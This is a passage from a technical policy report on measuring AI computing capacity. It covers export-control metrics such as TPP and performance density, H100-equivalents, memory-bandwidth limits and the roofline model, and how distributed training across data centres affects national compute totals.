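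Both units remain in US regulations. In 2023, the rules still controlled software designed for developing digital computers above 24 WT. Adding the chips' scores together gives about 160 WT for a server with eight H200s and 3 WT for one with eight B300s. A country that replaced its H200s with the same number of B300s would lose about 98% of its peak 64-bit speed and could drop down the Top500, even though its AI capacity had more than doubled.

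### Performance density and chips built to fit the limits

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on data exchange with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These largely kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 for AI work but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

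A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 became enough to bring a data-centre chip under control. That created another possible loophole, because a buyer could obtain the same total speed from a larger number of smaller chips. Officials therefore added performance density:

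performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The calculation includes only logic dies, not memory dies, and only those with newer, three-dimensional transistors.

| Control category | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| Most powerful | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

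A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a die of 500 square millimetres is below the speed limit of 4,800, but its density is 8, so it falls into the most powerful category. To stay out of both categories at that speed, it would need a density below 1.6 and therefore more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the area of the largest single die that standard equipment can print.

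NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, came in just under the new limits. It ran at 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its die measured about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, against the relevant limit of 3.2. NVIDIA had disabled part of a large chip, which lowered the density because the rule counts all of a logic die's area, including the disabled part. The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China accounted for around 15% of NVIDIA's sales while the company could legally export them, from late 2022 to October 2023 and from about February 2024 to April 2025.

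Density limits are designed to exempt any chip with a TPP below 1,600, however small it is. A buyer could therefore match the peak speed of one H200 with ten such chips, but would have to connect and power all ten and split the work among them.

A fixed density threshold also becomes easier to exceed as manufacturers fit more circuits into each square millimetre. To keep the rule from gradually spreading to ordinary graphics cards, the bureau exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that companies neither design nor market for data centres. The exemption works only if officials can tell data-centre chips from consumer ones, and that depends partly on how manufacturers market them.

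### Counting in H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, researchers often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch chose a reference chip because readers can picture it more easily than a total in operations per second. It chose 8-bit speed because the major AI laboratories now use 8-bit arithmetic widely for both training and inference.

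Epoch notes that the choice of format usually makes little difference, because speed tends to rise in proportion as numbers get shorter. The B300 is an exception, equal to 2.3 H100s at 8 bits but 3.4 by TPP. Part of the increase at 8 bits comes from packaging, since Blackwell chips combine two dies, and each half of a B300 is only about 14% faster than an H100.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, cites estimates that imply a still higher ratio of 3.79 Hoppers to one Blackwell. They put China's annual production capacity at 60,000 to 160,000 "Blackwell-equivalents", or 227,400 to 606,400 "Hopper-equivalents" (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200). The ratio matches the TPP of a higher-power Blackwell Ultra with a 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second. At the B300's 8-bit ratio, the same number of Blackwells would equal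 only about 136,000 to 364,000 Hoppers. Comparing such figures with Epoch's totals requires converting them first.

The conversion also ignores differences in memory. The H200 counts as exactly one H100 because the two have the same arithmetic speed, but NVIDIA reports that the H200's larger and faster memory lets it run one language model up to 1.9 times as fast.

The H100 is also now an old reference chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the chip's share of NVIDIA's AI revenue had dropped below 10%, while the B300 brought in the majority. An obsolete chip can still serve as a consistent unit, as horsepower does for engines. A move to 4-bit arithmetic would be harder to handle, because the H100 has no listed 4-bit speed to divide by. Epoch would have to use the H100's 8-bit speed instead or choose a newer reference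 chip and recalculate its past figures.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI chip sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million were in operation, assuming chips enter use three months after sale. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch's sales database span a factor of about two. The estimates are most certain for NVIDIA, which discloses the most, and least certain for Amazon's chips. The database covers five large chip designers and does not subtract retired chips, though Epoch expects retirements to have little effect because recent sales make up most of the total.

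### Processors without a clear operation count

All of these methods assume that a chip's peak speed is fixed when it leaves the factory. In 2006 this was untrue of field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer can rearrange. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some of them had no built-in 64-bit arithmetic but could be programmed to perform it. Their rating would probably depend on the manufacturer's experience of configuring them, which is hard for an outsider to check.

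Analogue chips are hard to rate by TPP for a different reason. Many store a model's numbers as electrical conductances and multiply by applying a voltage, so that the resulting current is the answer. An engineer can count these multiplications, but calculating TPP also requires a bit length, and electrical noise limits an analogue chip's precision in a way that does not correspond neatly to a number of bits. The operations can also be hard to count. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described in *Nature* an analogue optical computer that passes a signal repeatedly through light-based and electronic parts until it settles on an answer, and the number of passes depends on the problem.

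Photonic processors, which calculate with light, may have ratings that look like those of electronic chips. The company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 1,048, well below every US limit. However, the processor uses a format in which groups of numbers share a scale factor, so a regulator would first have to decide whether 16 is the right bit length.

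Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which stay idle until they receive enough signals and then send a brief pulse. The amount of work a chip does therefore varies with the input. Zhejiang University in China gave the size of its 2025 machine, Darwin Monkey, as more than two billion artificial neurons. That figure indicates how large a network the machine can hold, and there is no standard way to convert it into FLOP/s.

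A chip with a model built into its circuits can have a fairly clear operation count that is still misleading. In 2026 the start-up Taalas presented a chip permanently wired to run Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company reported a speed of about 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for one user. A conventional chip needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so matching that speed would take about 270 trillion operations per second. But the Taalas chip cannot train a model or switch to a substantially different one. A national inventory that added this figure to its GPU total would therefore overstate the capacity available for training or for running other models.

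Some of these designs may also fall outside the legal definition. The 2023 rule covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and lists in-memory processors and programmable chips among its examples. A related entry for complete computers includes analogue machines only if they contain a chip that exceeds the limits for the most powerful category. Under this wording, a purely analogue accelerator appears to fall outside both entries, however fast it is.

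## Memory: why peak speed misstates usable compute

A chip's usable speed is often well below its peak because its processors sit idle when memory can't supply data fast enough. The size of the loss depends on the task, and two chips with very different TPPs can do some AI work at almost the same speed.

### The roofline model

Engineers estimate usable speed with the roofline model, which takes the lower of two limits:

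usable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its processing units. Operations per byte is the number of calculations a task requires for each byte the chip fetches. On a graph, usable speed rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then levels off at the chip's peak speed, a shape that gives the roofline model its name.

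Dividing peak speed by bandwidth gives the break-even point. NVIDIA lists the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 trillion bytes per second, and its dense 16-bit peak speed is 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its break-even point is about 206 operations per byte. The same calculation in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives 214 for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with a slightly lower peak speed. A task that performs fewer operations per byte than the break-even point is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while a task that performs more is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

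### Generating text on an H200 and an H20

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. The chip uses each 16-bit parameter, which takes up two bytes, for one multiplication and one addition, so it performs one operation per byte. An H200 can read at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so when it serves a single user it can reach only 4.8 trillion operations per second, about 0.5% of its peak.

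The H20, which NVIDIA designed to fit the 2023 export limits, has much slower arithmetic but similar memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts its bandwidth at 4.0 trillion bytes per second and its 8-bit speed at 296 trillion operations per second, which is equivalent to 148 trillion at 16 bits. The H20 has 15% of the H200's peak speed, but for a single user it reaches 4.0 trillion operations per second, or 83% of what the H200 achieves.

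Llama 3.1 8B's parameters fill about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H200 can read them all 300 times a second and an H20 can do so 250 times. Both chips need one full read per token, so these are also their maximum tokens per second for one user. The H200's arithmetic speed alone would allow more than 60,000. The Taalas chip can reach about 17,000 because the parameters are built into its circuits and don't have to be fetched.

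Operators improve on this by batching, or processing several users' requests together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once for the whole batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the general formula. With M tokens in the batch, one for each user, a layer of N × K parameters takes 2MNK operations and the chip reads 2NK bytes of 16-bit parameters, which works out to M operations per byte.

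| Users in the batch | H200, trillion operations per second | H20, trillion operations per second | H200 ÷ H20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 38.4 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 153.6 | 128 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 307.2 | 148 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 614.4 | 148 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 989.5 | 148 | 6.7 |

The H20 reaches its peak speed at 37 users and the H200 at about 206. The gap in speed between the chips matches the gap in their TPPs only once both have reached their peaks.

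Switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't change these break-even points. Each parameter takes half as many bytes and the peak speed doubles, so both chips can generate tokens twice as fast, but the H20 still reaches its limit at 37 users.

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, unlike those of a reply, so a single user's 2,000-token prompt allows roughly 2,000 operations per byte. Training also processes many tokens at once. For both prompt reading and training, the H20 is usually compute-bound and much slower than the H200.

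*Think Before You Grid-Search* reports that text generation stays below the H20's break-even point at realistic batch sizes. Its case study uses a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts per token, each expert handles about 8 tokens on average in a batch of 256 users. The chip then performs about 8 operations for each byte of expert parameters, not 256, so the table's second row, rather than its last, applies to that part of the work.

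The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs can run well below it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared an H100 with an L40S, an NVIDIA GPU with less than half the memory bandwidth, on small batches with 16-bit parameters. The roofline model predicts that the H100 would be faster, but the L40S matched or beat it on four of the five layer types tested because the small tasks left much of the larger chip idle. The H100 was faster only on the widest layer, which had 128,256 outputs. Adding bandwidth to a compute measure corrects a large error for some tasks, but it does not predict how fast a given program will run.

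### Capacity as a separate limit

Memory bandwidth determines how quickly a chip can read data from its memory, and capacity determines how much data fits there. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which exceeds the H100's 80 gigabytes and nearly fills the H200's 141. An operator can split the model across several chips, use a shorter number format or keep part of the data in slower memory.

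Each user also needs memory for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation while the model generates text. In Llama 2 70B, this cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision.

NVIDIA's comparison of the two chips shows the effect. NVIDIA ran Llama 2 70B with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and replies of 128, so each user needed about 0.7 gigabytes of cache. At 8 bits each, the parameters would take 70 gigabytes, leaving about 10 on the H100 and 71 on the H200. NVIDIA used batches of 8 on the H100 and 32 on the H200. A batch of 32 would have needed about 22 gigabytes of cache, more than the H100 had left. The H200 has only 1.4 times the H100's bandwidth, so the larger batch probably explains most of the rest of its 1.9-fold advantage.

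Capacity matters even more for AI agents, which work in many steps and can build up very long records. A 100,000-token session on a model of the same design would need about 33 gigabytes of cache. An H200 would have room for two such sessions, far fewer than the 206 users it needs to reach its peak speed. The chip also has to read each user's cache separately, so batching doesn't reduce those reads. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force operators to move cache data to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

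A chip can have high memory capacity but low bandwidth, or the reverse. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists Intel's Crescent Island with 160 gigabytes of memory, more than the H200, but low bandwidth. Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes but can read them at 80 terabytes per second, about 17 times the H200's rate. Storing Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per parameter would take 70 of these chips.

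### How memory entered export controls

Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025. A restriction on HBM therefore affects few buyers outside AI, unlike the old limits on computer speed, which soon covered ordinary office machines.

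In December 2024 the United States began to control exports of HBM sold separately from processors. The control applied to memory with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. It addressed a gap in the limits on finished AI chips, which could not stop a Chinese company from buying foreign memory and packaging it with its own processors.

Officials then began restricting finished chips by bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 and other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The H20's TPP was still below the 2023 threshold.

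Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the standard type of main memory, and HBM is a form of it. If a chip reaches either limit, officials presume that they will deny the licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate at which data can move between the chip and all its DRAM, including HBM inside the package and separate memory chips outside it. Exporters can leave out memory that the chip reaches remotely over an interconnect, but only if they count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

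The next table applies both limits to several chips. The TPPs and bandwidths, except the H20's, come from specifications in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Below both limits? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
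| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| NVIDIA Rubin | about 200,000 | 20,000 or more | No |

### Whether a second limit is worth the cost

The bandwidth limit makes no difference to any chip in this table, because the two that exceed it also exceed the TPP limit. It would matter if a manufacturer designed a chip to stay under a TPP limit, as NVIDIA did with the H20. Suppose NVIDIA reduced the B200's arithmetic speed to a TPP of 20,000 but kept its memory. The chip would pass a test based on TPP alone, and it could generate text for a single user about 1.7 times as fast as an H200.

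The H100 and H200 also have the same TPP, although *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the H200 as an upgrade aimed at generating text. IAPS calls both of the rule's limits proxies for the ability to train advanced AI, and says that higher bandwidth makes it possible to train larger models and use chips more efficiently. Higher bandwidth does help with training, but the roofline model suggests that it matters more for running models. A government that cares only about training therefore has less reason to add a bandwidth limit.

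In 2006 officials rejected bandwidth as part of APP, partly because manufacturers would have had to hand over more confidential data. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle now, since companies advertise the memory bandwidth of their AI chips. Under the 2026 rule, applicants must report TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the DRAM inside the package and peak power use. The required laboratory tests cover all of these except peak power use. Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have limits, but officials will already have the data if they later decide to restrict DRAM capacity or interconnect bandwidth.

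The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or roughly 17 minutes per application. This seems low for a process with nine certifications and does not appear to include the laboratory's work. But most of the certifications concern supply, customers and security, so the bandwidth limit accounts for only a small part of the burden.

Deciding which memory to count is harder than collecting the bandwidth figure. Groq's first chip keeps its data in SRAM, a faster type of memory on the processor itself. It has no DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth is zero, although it reads its memory far faster than an H200 does. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* lists a successor, NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU, at about 150 terabytes per second. One chip holds only half a gigabyte, but a rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, enough for a large model. According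 to the bureau's summary, the 2026 rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it was published, so the newer design should not qualify. A country that copied the definition without that condition would miss this kind of hardware.

The interconnect exclusion leaves another gap because a designer could move some memory traffic onto an interconnect, where the rule requires disclosure but sets no maximum. Officials review each case, so they could still refuse the licence.

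Both limits will also need revision. NVIDIA's A100 had a memory bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second in 2020, and Rubin, which reached the market in 2026, has at least ten times as much. If officials raised only the TPP limit, the bandwidth limit would still block new chips.

### Measuring the capacity to run AI agents

Planners face the same problem when they add up chips. A country with 100,000 H20s has the equivalent of about 15,000 H200s by peak speed, but about 83,000 by memory bandwidth. Peak speed is a better guide to how much training the country could do, and memory bandwidth is a better guide to how many users it could serve in small batches.

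One option is to publish memory bandwidth as a separate total. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year, and calls this a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. The 90% confidence interval, 68 to 75 million, reflects uncertainty about which versions of each chip companies sold. The total includes chips that may never be used.

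Epoch has also tried combining several features into one score. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch then applied the index to its chip sales data. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run AI agents, summed over all chips sold to date, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6 times. Capacity per unit of 8-bit speed therefore grew about 1.8 times, mostly because newer chips are better suited to running agents.

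Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 4.6 and 2.6 figures can be compared with each other because both measure the accumulated total, but not with this one, which measures new sales.

An index like Epoch's is easier to use than separate figures for arithmetic, memory and communication, but it depends on assumptions about what agents do. If their sessions became much longer, memory capacity would matter more, and the same chips could rank differently. Epoch would then have to recalculate earlier years to keep the series comparable. Researchers can use a revised dataset, but if a regulator had made the index a legal limit, the revision would change which chips need a licence.

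## Networks: when separate machines count as one computer

The OECD warns, in a note to a chart in the Blueprint, that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one with the same total speed. The chart adds up the Linpack speeds of each country's machines on the November 2022 Top500 list. China had 162 machines and the United States had 127, but the US had 44% of the total speed, Japan 13% and China 11%. The OECD treated these totals as only a preliminary proxy.

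Since then, developers have trained single models across sites a thousand kilometres or more apart. Whether separate machines count as one computer now depends on the links between them, the task and the training method.

### Links inside and between data centres

Chip makers usually quote link speeds in bytes per second and network operators in bits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so 400 Gbit/s equals 50 GB/s.

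The fastest links connect chips inside one computer. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *X-MoE*, which describes training on the US supercomputer Frontier, reports about 200 GB/s between GPUs in the same node (one computer in a cluster) and about 25 GB/s between nodes. The AI company Imbue describes a cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 computers, in which each GPU could send and receive at 50 GB/s. Between data centres, speed depends mostly on how much fibre capacity the owner pays for. Home connections are the slowest of these, typically uploading at around 60 Mbit/s (0.0075 GB/s), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

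How much these differences matter depends on how developers divide the work. Training material from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describes several methods. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across GPUs, which then have to exchange results within every layer. Argonne advises keeping those GPUs in the same node.

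Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic because the system sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts. On 64 of Frontier's GPUs, this exchange usually took more than half the training time for a model with many specialised experts, but about 10% for a conventional mixture-of-experts model.

Software can recover some of the loss. In *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, Simpson (2026) describes work on a model of about a trillion parameters using shared public machines. People had considered this impractical, partly because of interconnect bottlenecks.

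### A worked example

Suppose several data centres each hold a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. In every training step, each site trains its copy on one batch of data. The sites then average their changes to keep the copies identical.

1. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of changes takes up 140 GB.
2. In a common method called ring all-reduce, the participants pass portions of the data around a ring, first to add them up and then to share the totals. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give the multiplier for N participants as 2(N − 1)/N. Each participant therefore sends 140 GB if there are two, 245 GB if there are eight, and close to 280 GB if there are many.
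3. Dividing 280 GB by the link speed gives the time for one synchronisation.

| Link speed in each direction | One synchronisation | Average per step, if every 500 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 900 GB/s | 0.3 seconds | 0.0006 seconds |
| 400 Gbit/s | 5.6 seconds | 0.011 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 22 seconds | 0.045 seconds |
| 5 Gbit/s | 7.5 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| 60 Mbit/s | 10.4 hours | 75 seconds |

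NVIDIA advertises 900 GB/s for the H100's links to other chips in the same server, but that figure adds the two directions together. A real H100 would take about 0.6 seconds.

Douillard and colleagues measure the effect of these delays as compute utilisation:

compute utilisation = calculation time ÷ (calculation time + communication time)

If each step takes five seconds to calculate, sites that synchronise after every step over a 100 Gbit/s link spend 18% of their time calculating. Synchronising every 500 steps raises this to 99%. An official who added up the sites' speeds would overstate their usable speed more than fivefold in the first case and be almost exactly right in the second. But the copies of the model diverge between synchronisations, so the model may learn less from 500 steps than it would in a single data centre.

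### Experiments across distant sites

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), the best-known way of synchronising less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a set number of steps, then sends only the overall change in that copy. A second calculation combines the changes and updates every copy. Epoch AI reports that the researchers could leave up to 500 steps between synchronisations with only a small loss of performance.

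Streaming DiLoCo, which followed in 2025, sends the model in fragments while training continues and shortens each number to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined bandwidth saving at about 100-fold. In the 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, a site can also keep training when another is slow or has failed.

The table compares four tests at larger scale.

| Test | Parameters | Connection | How it reduced communication | Result |
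|---|---:|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet, up to 14 nodes | Synchronised every 100 steps, at 8 bits | Calculated for about 38 minutes, then synchronised for 7 |
| NVIDIA's two-site test | 340 billion | Two data centres about 1,000 km apart | Overlapped communication with other work | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Internet | Synchronised every 30 steps, with updates over 146 times smaller | Similar scores to some older models trained in one place |
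| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2–5 Gbit/s | Sent one fragment per step | About the same speed as in one data centre |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes shrinking each update by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That works out to an upload of about 2 GB per participant at each synchronisation, instead of 288 GB at 32 bits per value, although each participant also has to download the others' updates.

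The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. The two models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 had nearly twice as much, so this comparison doesn't show how much the slow links affected performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is a weak model to compare against by 2026 standards.

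Google's comparison is better controlled because Google trained the same kind of model with both methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for conventional training. These comparisons only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters. In simulations with eight data centres, the new method cut the required bandwidth 236-fold, from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s.

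Douillard also reports that the 12-billion-parameter run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation over the same links. The technical paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged more bandwidth. NVIDIA's test supports that point, since its two sites shared a model 28 times as large and lost less than 4% of their speed. However, NVIDIA was demonstrating its own software.

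Shortening the updates has a limit. In Douillard and colleagues' tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the model's error by 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. Another way to relax synchronisation is to let the copies agree only approximately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* does this and reports training progress close to DiLoCo's on models of up to a billion parameters.

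### How well separate machines add up

Google's team also simulated a training run in which extra chips became available partway through. These chips were at other locations and doubled the total number for half of the work. Ideally, this would cut the run to 75% of its original length, and with Decoupled DiLoCo it did. With conventional synchronisation, the run took 2% longer than it would have without the extra chips.

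Other evidence suggests a larger loss. Epoch AI estimates that going from one DiLoCo node to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same penalty applies to each eightfold increase, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised one. By this rule, the OECD's ten supercomputers would do the work of about 6.4. Google's results with eight groups of chips imply a figure closer to ten, at least for the models it tested.

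Hardware failures reduce the amount of useful computing a system does, even within a single site. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Douillard and colleagues simulated this case and found that conventional training would spend 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the system into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. DeepMind's public summary compares the 88% with the 27%, but 58% is the fairer baseline.

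Epoch AI expects training runs over the internet to use far less compute than the largest runs this decade, mainly because organisers will struggle to gather enough chips. The largest internet runs it counted in December 2025 had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest centralised runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both rates continued. Covenant-72B, an internet run finished a few months later, used roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is within the range Epoch had already reported.

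A company that owns several large data centres faces a much easier problem, since it can lay its own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a hypothetical run on 23 US sites with 10 gigawatts of power between them, joined by 4,800 km of cable:

- Each batch takes about five seconds to process.
- Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable.
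- With links of 6 million Gbit/s, a full synchronisation of a 72-trillion-parameter model takes about 220 milliseconds, so training slows by less than 5%.
- The network costs about $410 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

This plan synchronises after every batch and so avoids DiLoCo's loss of quality, but it assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating the chips within each site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of its time, runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP could not finish efficiently within three months, because moving data would take longer than calculating. The hypothetical run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, so its main obstacle may be inside the data centres.

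### How rules have drawn the boundary

The CTP rules of the 1990s did not add together the performance of computers on an ordinary network. The US chip controls of October 2022 instead treated link speed as a property of each chip. Their limit of 600 GB/s, which NVIDIA designed the H800 to stay under, made sense only if slower links would make a chip much less useful in a large training system.

The worked example suggests why this was a weak test. The H800 exchanged data at 400 GB/s and the H100 at 900 GB/s, counting both directions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one exchange would take 1.4 seconds on the H800 and 0.6 seconds on the H100. If each step took five seconds to calculate, compute utilisation would fall from 89% on the H100 to 78% on the H800. Cutting the link speed by more than half would therefore reduce usable speed by only about an eighth. Real losses vary with how developers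 split the model, but a small loss is consistent with officials' decision to drop the test in 2023.

In October 2023, a US executive order on AI defined a whole cluster instead. Companies had to report a group of machines that met three conditions:

- The machines were in a single data centre.
- Links of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them, either directly or through other machines.
- Together they had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

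President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition is still a useful example of how such a boundary becomes outdated. It counted both integer and floating-point operations and did not specify a number format. Reaching 10^20 operations per second at peak dense speed takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 7,400 B300s are enough, if a regulator accepts 4-bit arithmetic as training.

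The link condition probably excluded few purpose-built AI clusters, since each GPU in Imbue's cluster already had a connection four times as fast as the condition's threshold. In that respect, it resembles the 20-megabyte test in the CTP formula.

The single-data-centre condition depends on how companies organise training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and it is unclear whether such a campus would count as one data centre or several. In Epoch's 23-site example, even the smallest site would run at about 6 × 10^20 operations per second, so every site would meet the speed condition. A register based on the order would list 23 clusters, which would be correct as a list of buildings but would understate the largest training run the sites could carry out together by a factor of more than ten.

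Officials can postpone this choice if an inventory records each site's speed and the bandwidth between sites. They could then regroup the data when training methods change, which a single national total would not allow.

Borders complicate the count further. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a test system with NVIDIA GPUs in Quebec and AMD GPUs in Atlanta, which engineers managed from computers in Frankfurt. Counting by location would divide the GPUs between Canada and the United States, while counting by control might assign them all to Germany. If countries chose different rules, the same chips could appear in two national totals or in neither.

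### Faster networks and remote use

The OECD asked governments to consider how 5G and 6G mobile networks would change AI compute but did not answer the question. The answer differs between using models and training them.

Text needs very little bandwidth. Even the Taalas chip's 17,000 tokens per second come to about half a megabit per second, assuming four bytes per token, so an ordinary home connection could carry its output. People can already use a language model in another country, and a faster network improves this little. Video and camera images require far more data, so 5G and 6G could allow more of their processing to move from devices to data centres.

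Latency, the delay before data arrives, matters for machines that must react quickly. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through ordinary fibre, and faster transmission equipment does not change that. Suppose a robot needs an answer within 20 milliseconds, and the mobile network and the AI model together take 10. The remaining 10 milliseconds allow a round trip to a data centre at most 1,000 km away by cable. If a better mobile network saved 4 milliseconds, the limit would rise to 1,400 km. More of the country's existing chips would then be close enough for the robot to use.

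Mobile networks are unlikely to make phones part of a large training system. Synchronising the 70-billion-parameter model would take an hour even at ten times today's typical home upload speed, and a phone does not have enough memory to hold the model.

Faster optical links could do more for training, although better compression may matter as much. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fibre. Sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates that one wavelength could carry. At the simulated rates, an update for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 0.4 seconds instead of 1.3. Designing the link to tolerate 2% downtime added only another 6%. National statistics on fibre capacity would not reflect the threefold gain because it comes from software.

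The 5-bit requirement comes from a model with only 22,000 parameters, so it may not hold for large ones. Reddy also found that 1 bit per value was enough for a 70-million-parameter language model early in training. In Google's test on a much larger model, 1-bit updates raised the error by 83%.

### The forecast that AI would move to the edge

For some jobs, personal devices can together do the work of a very large computer. Strier gave the example of Folding@home, a volunteer project that uses home computers to simulate how proteins move. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than all the Top500 supercomputers combined at the time. The work suits home computers because the project can divide it into many separate pieces. Training an AI model at that peak speed for 100 days would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the machines could sustain that speed only if the volunteers'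 connections kept them all supplied with updates.

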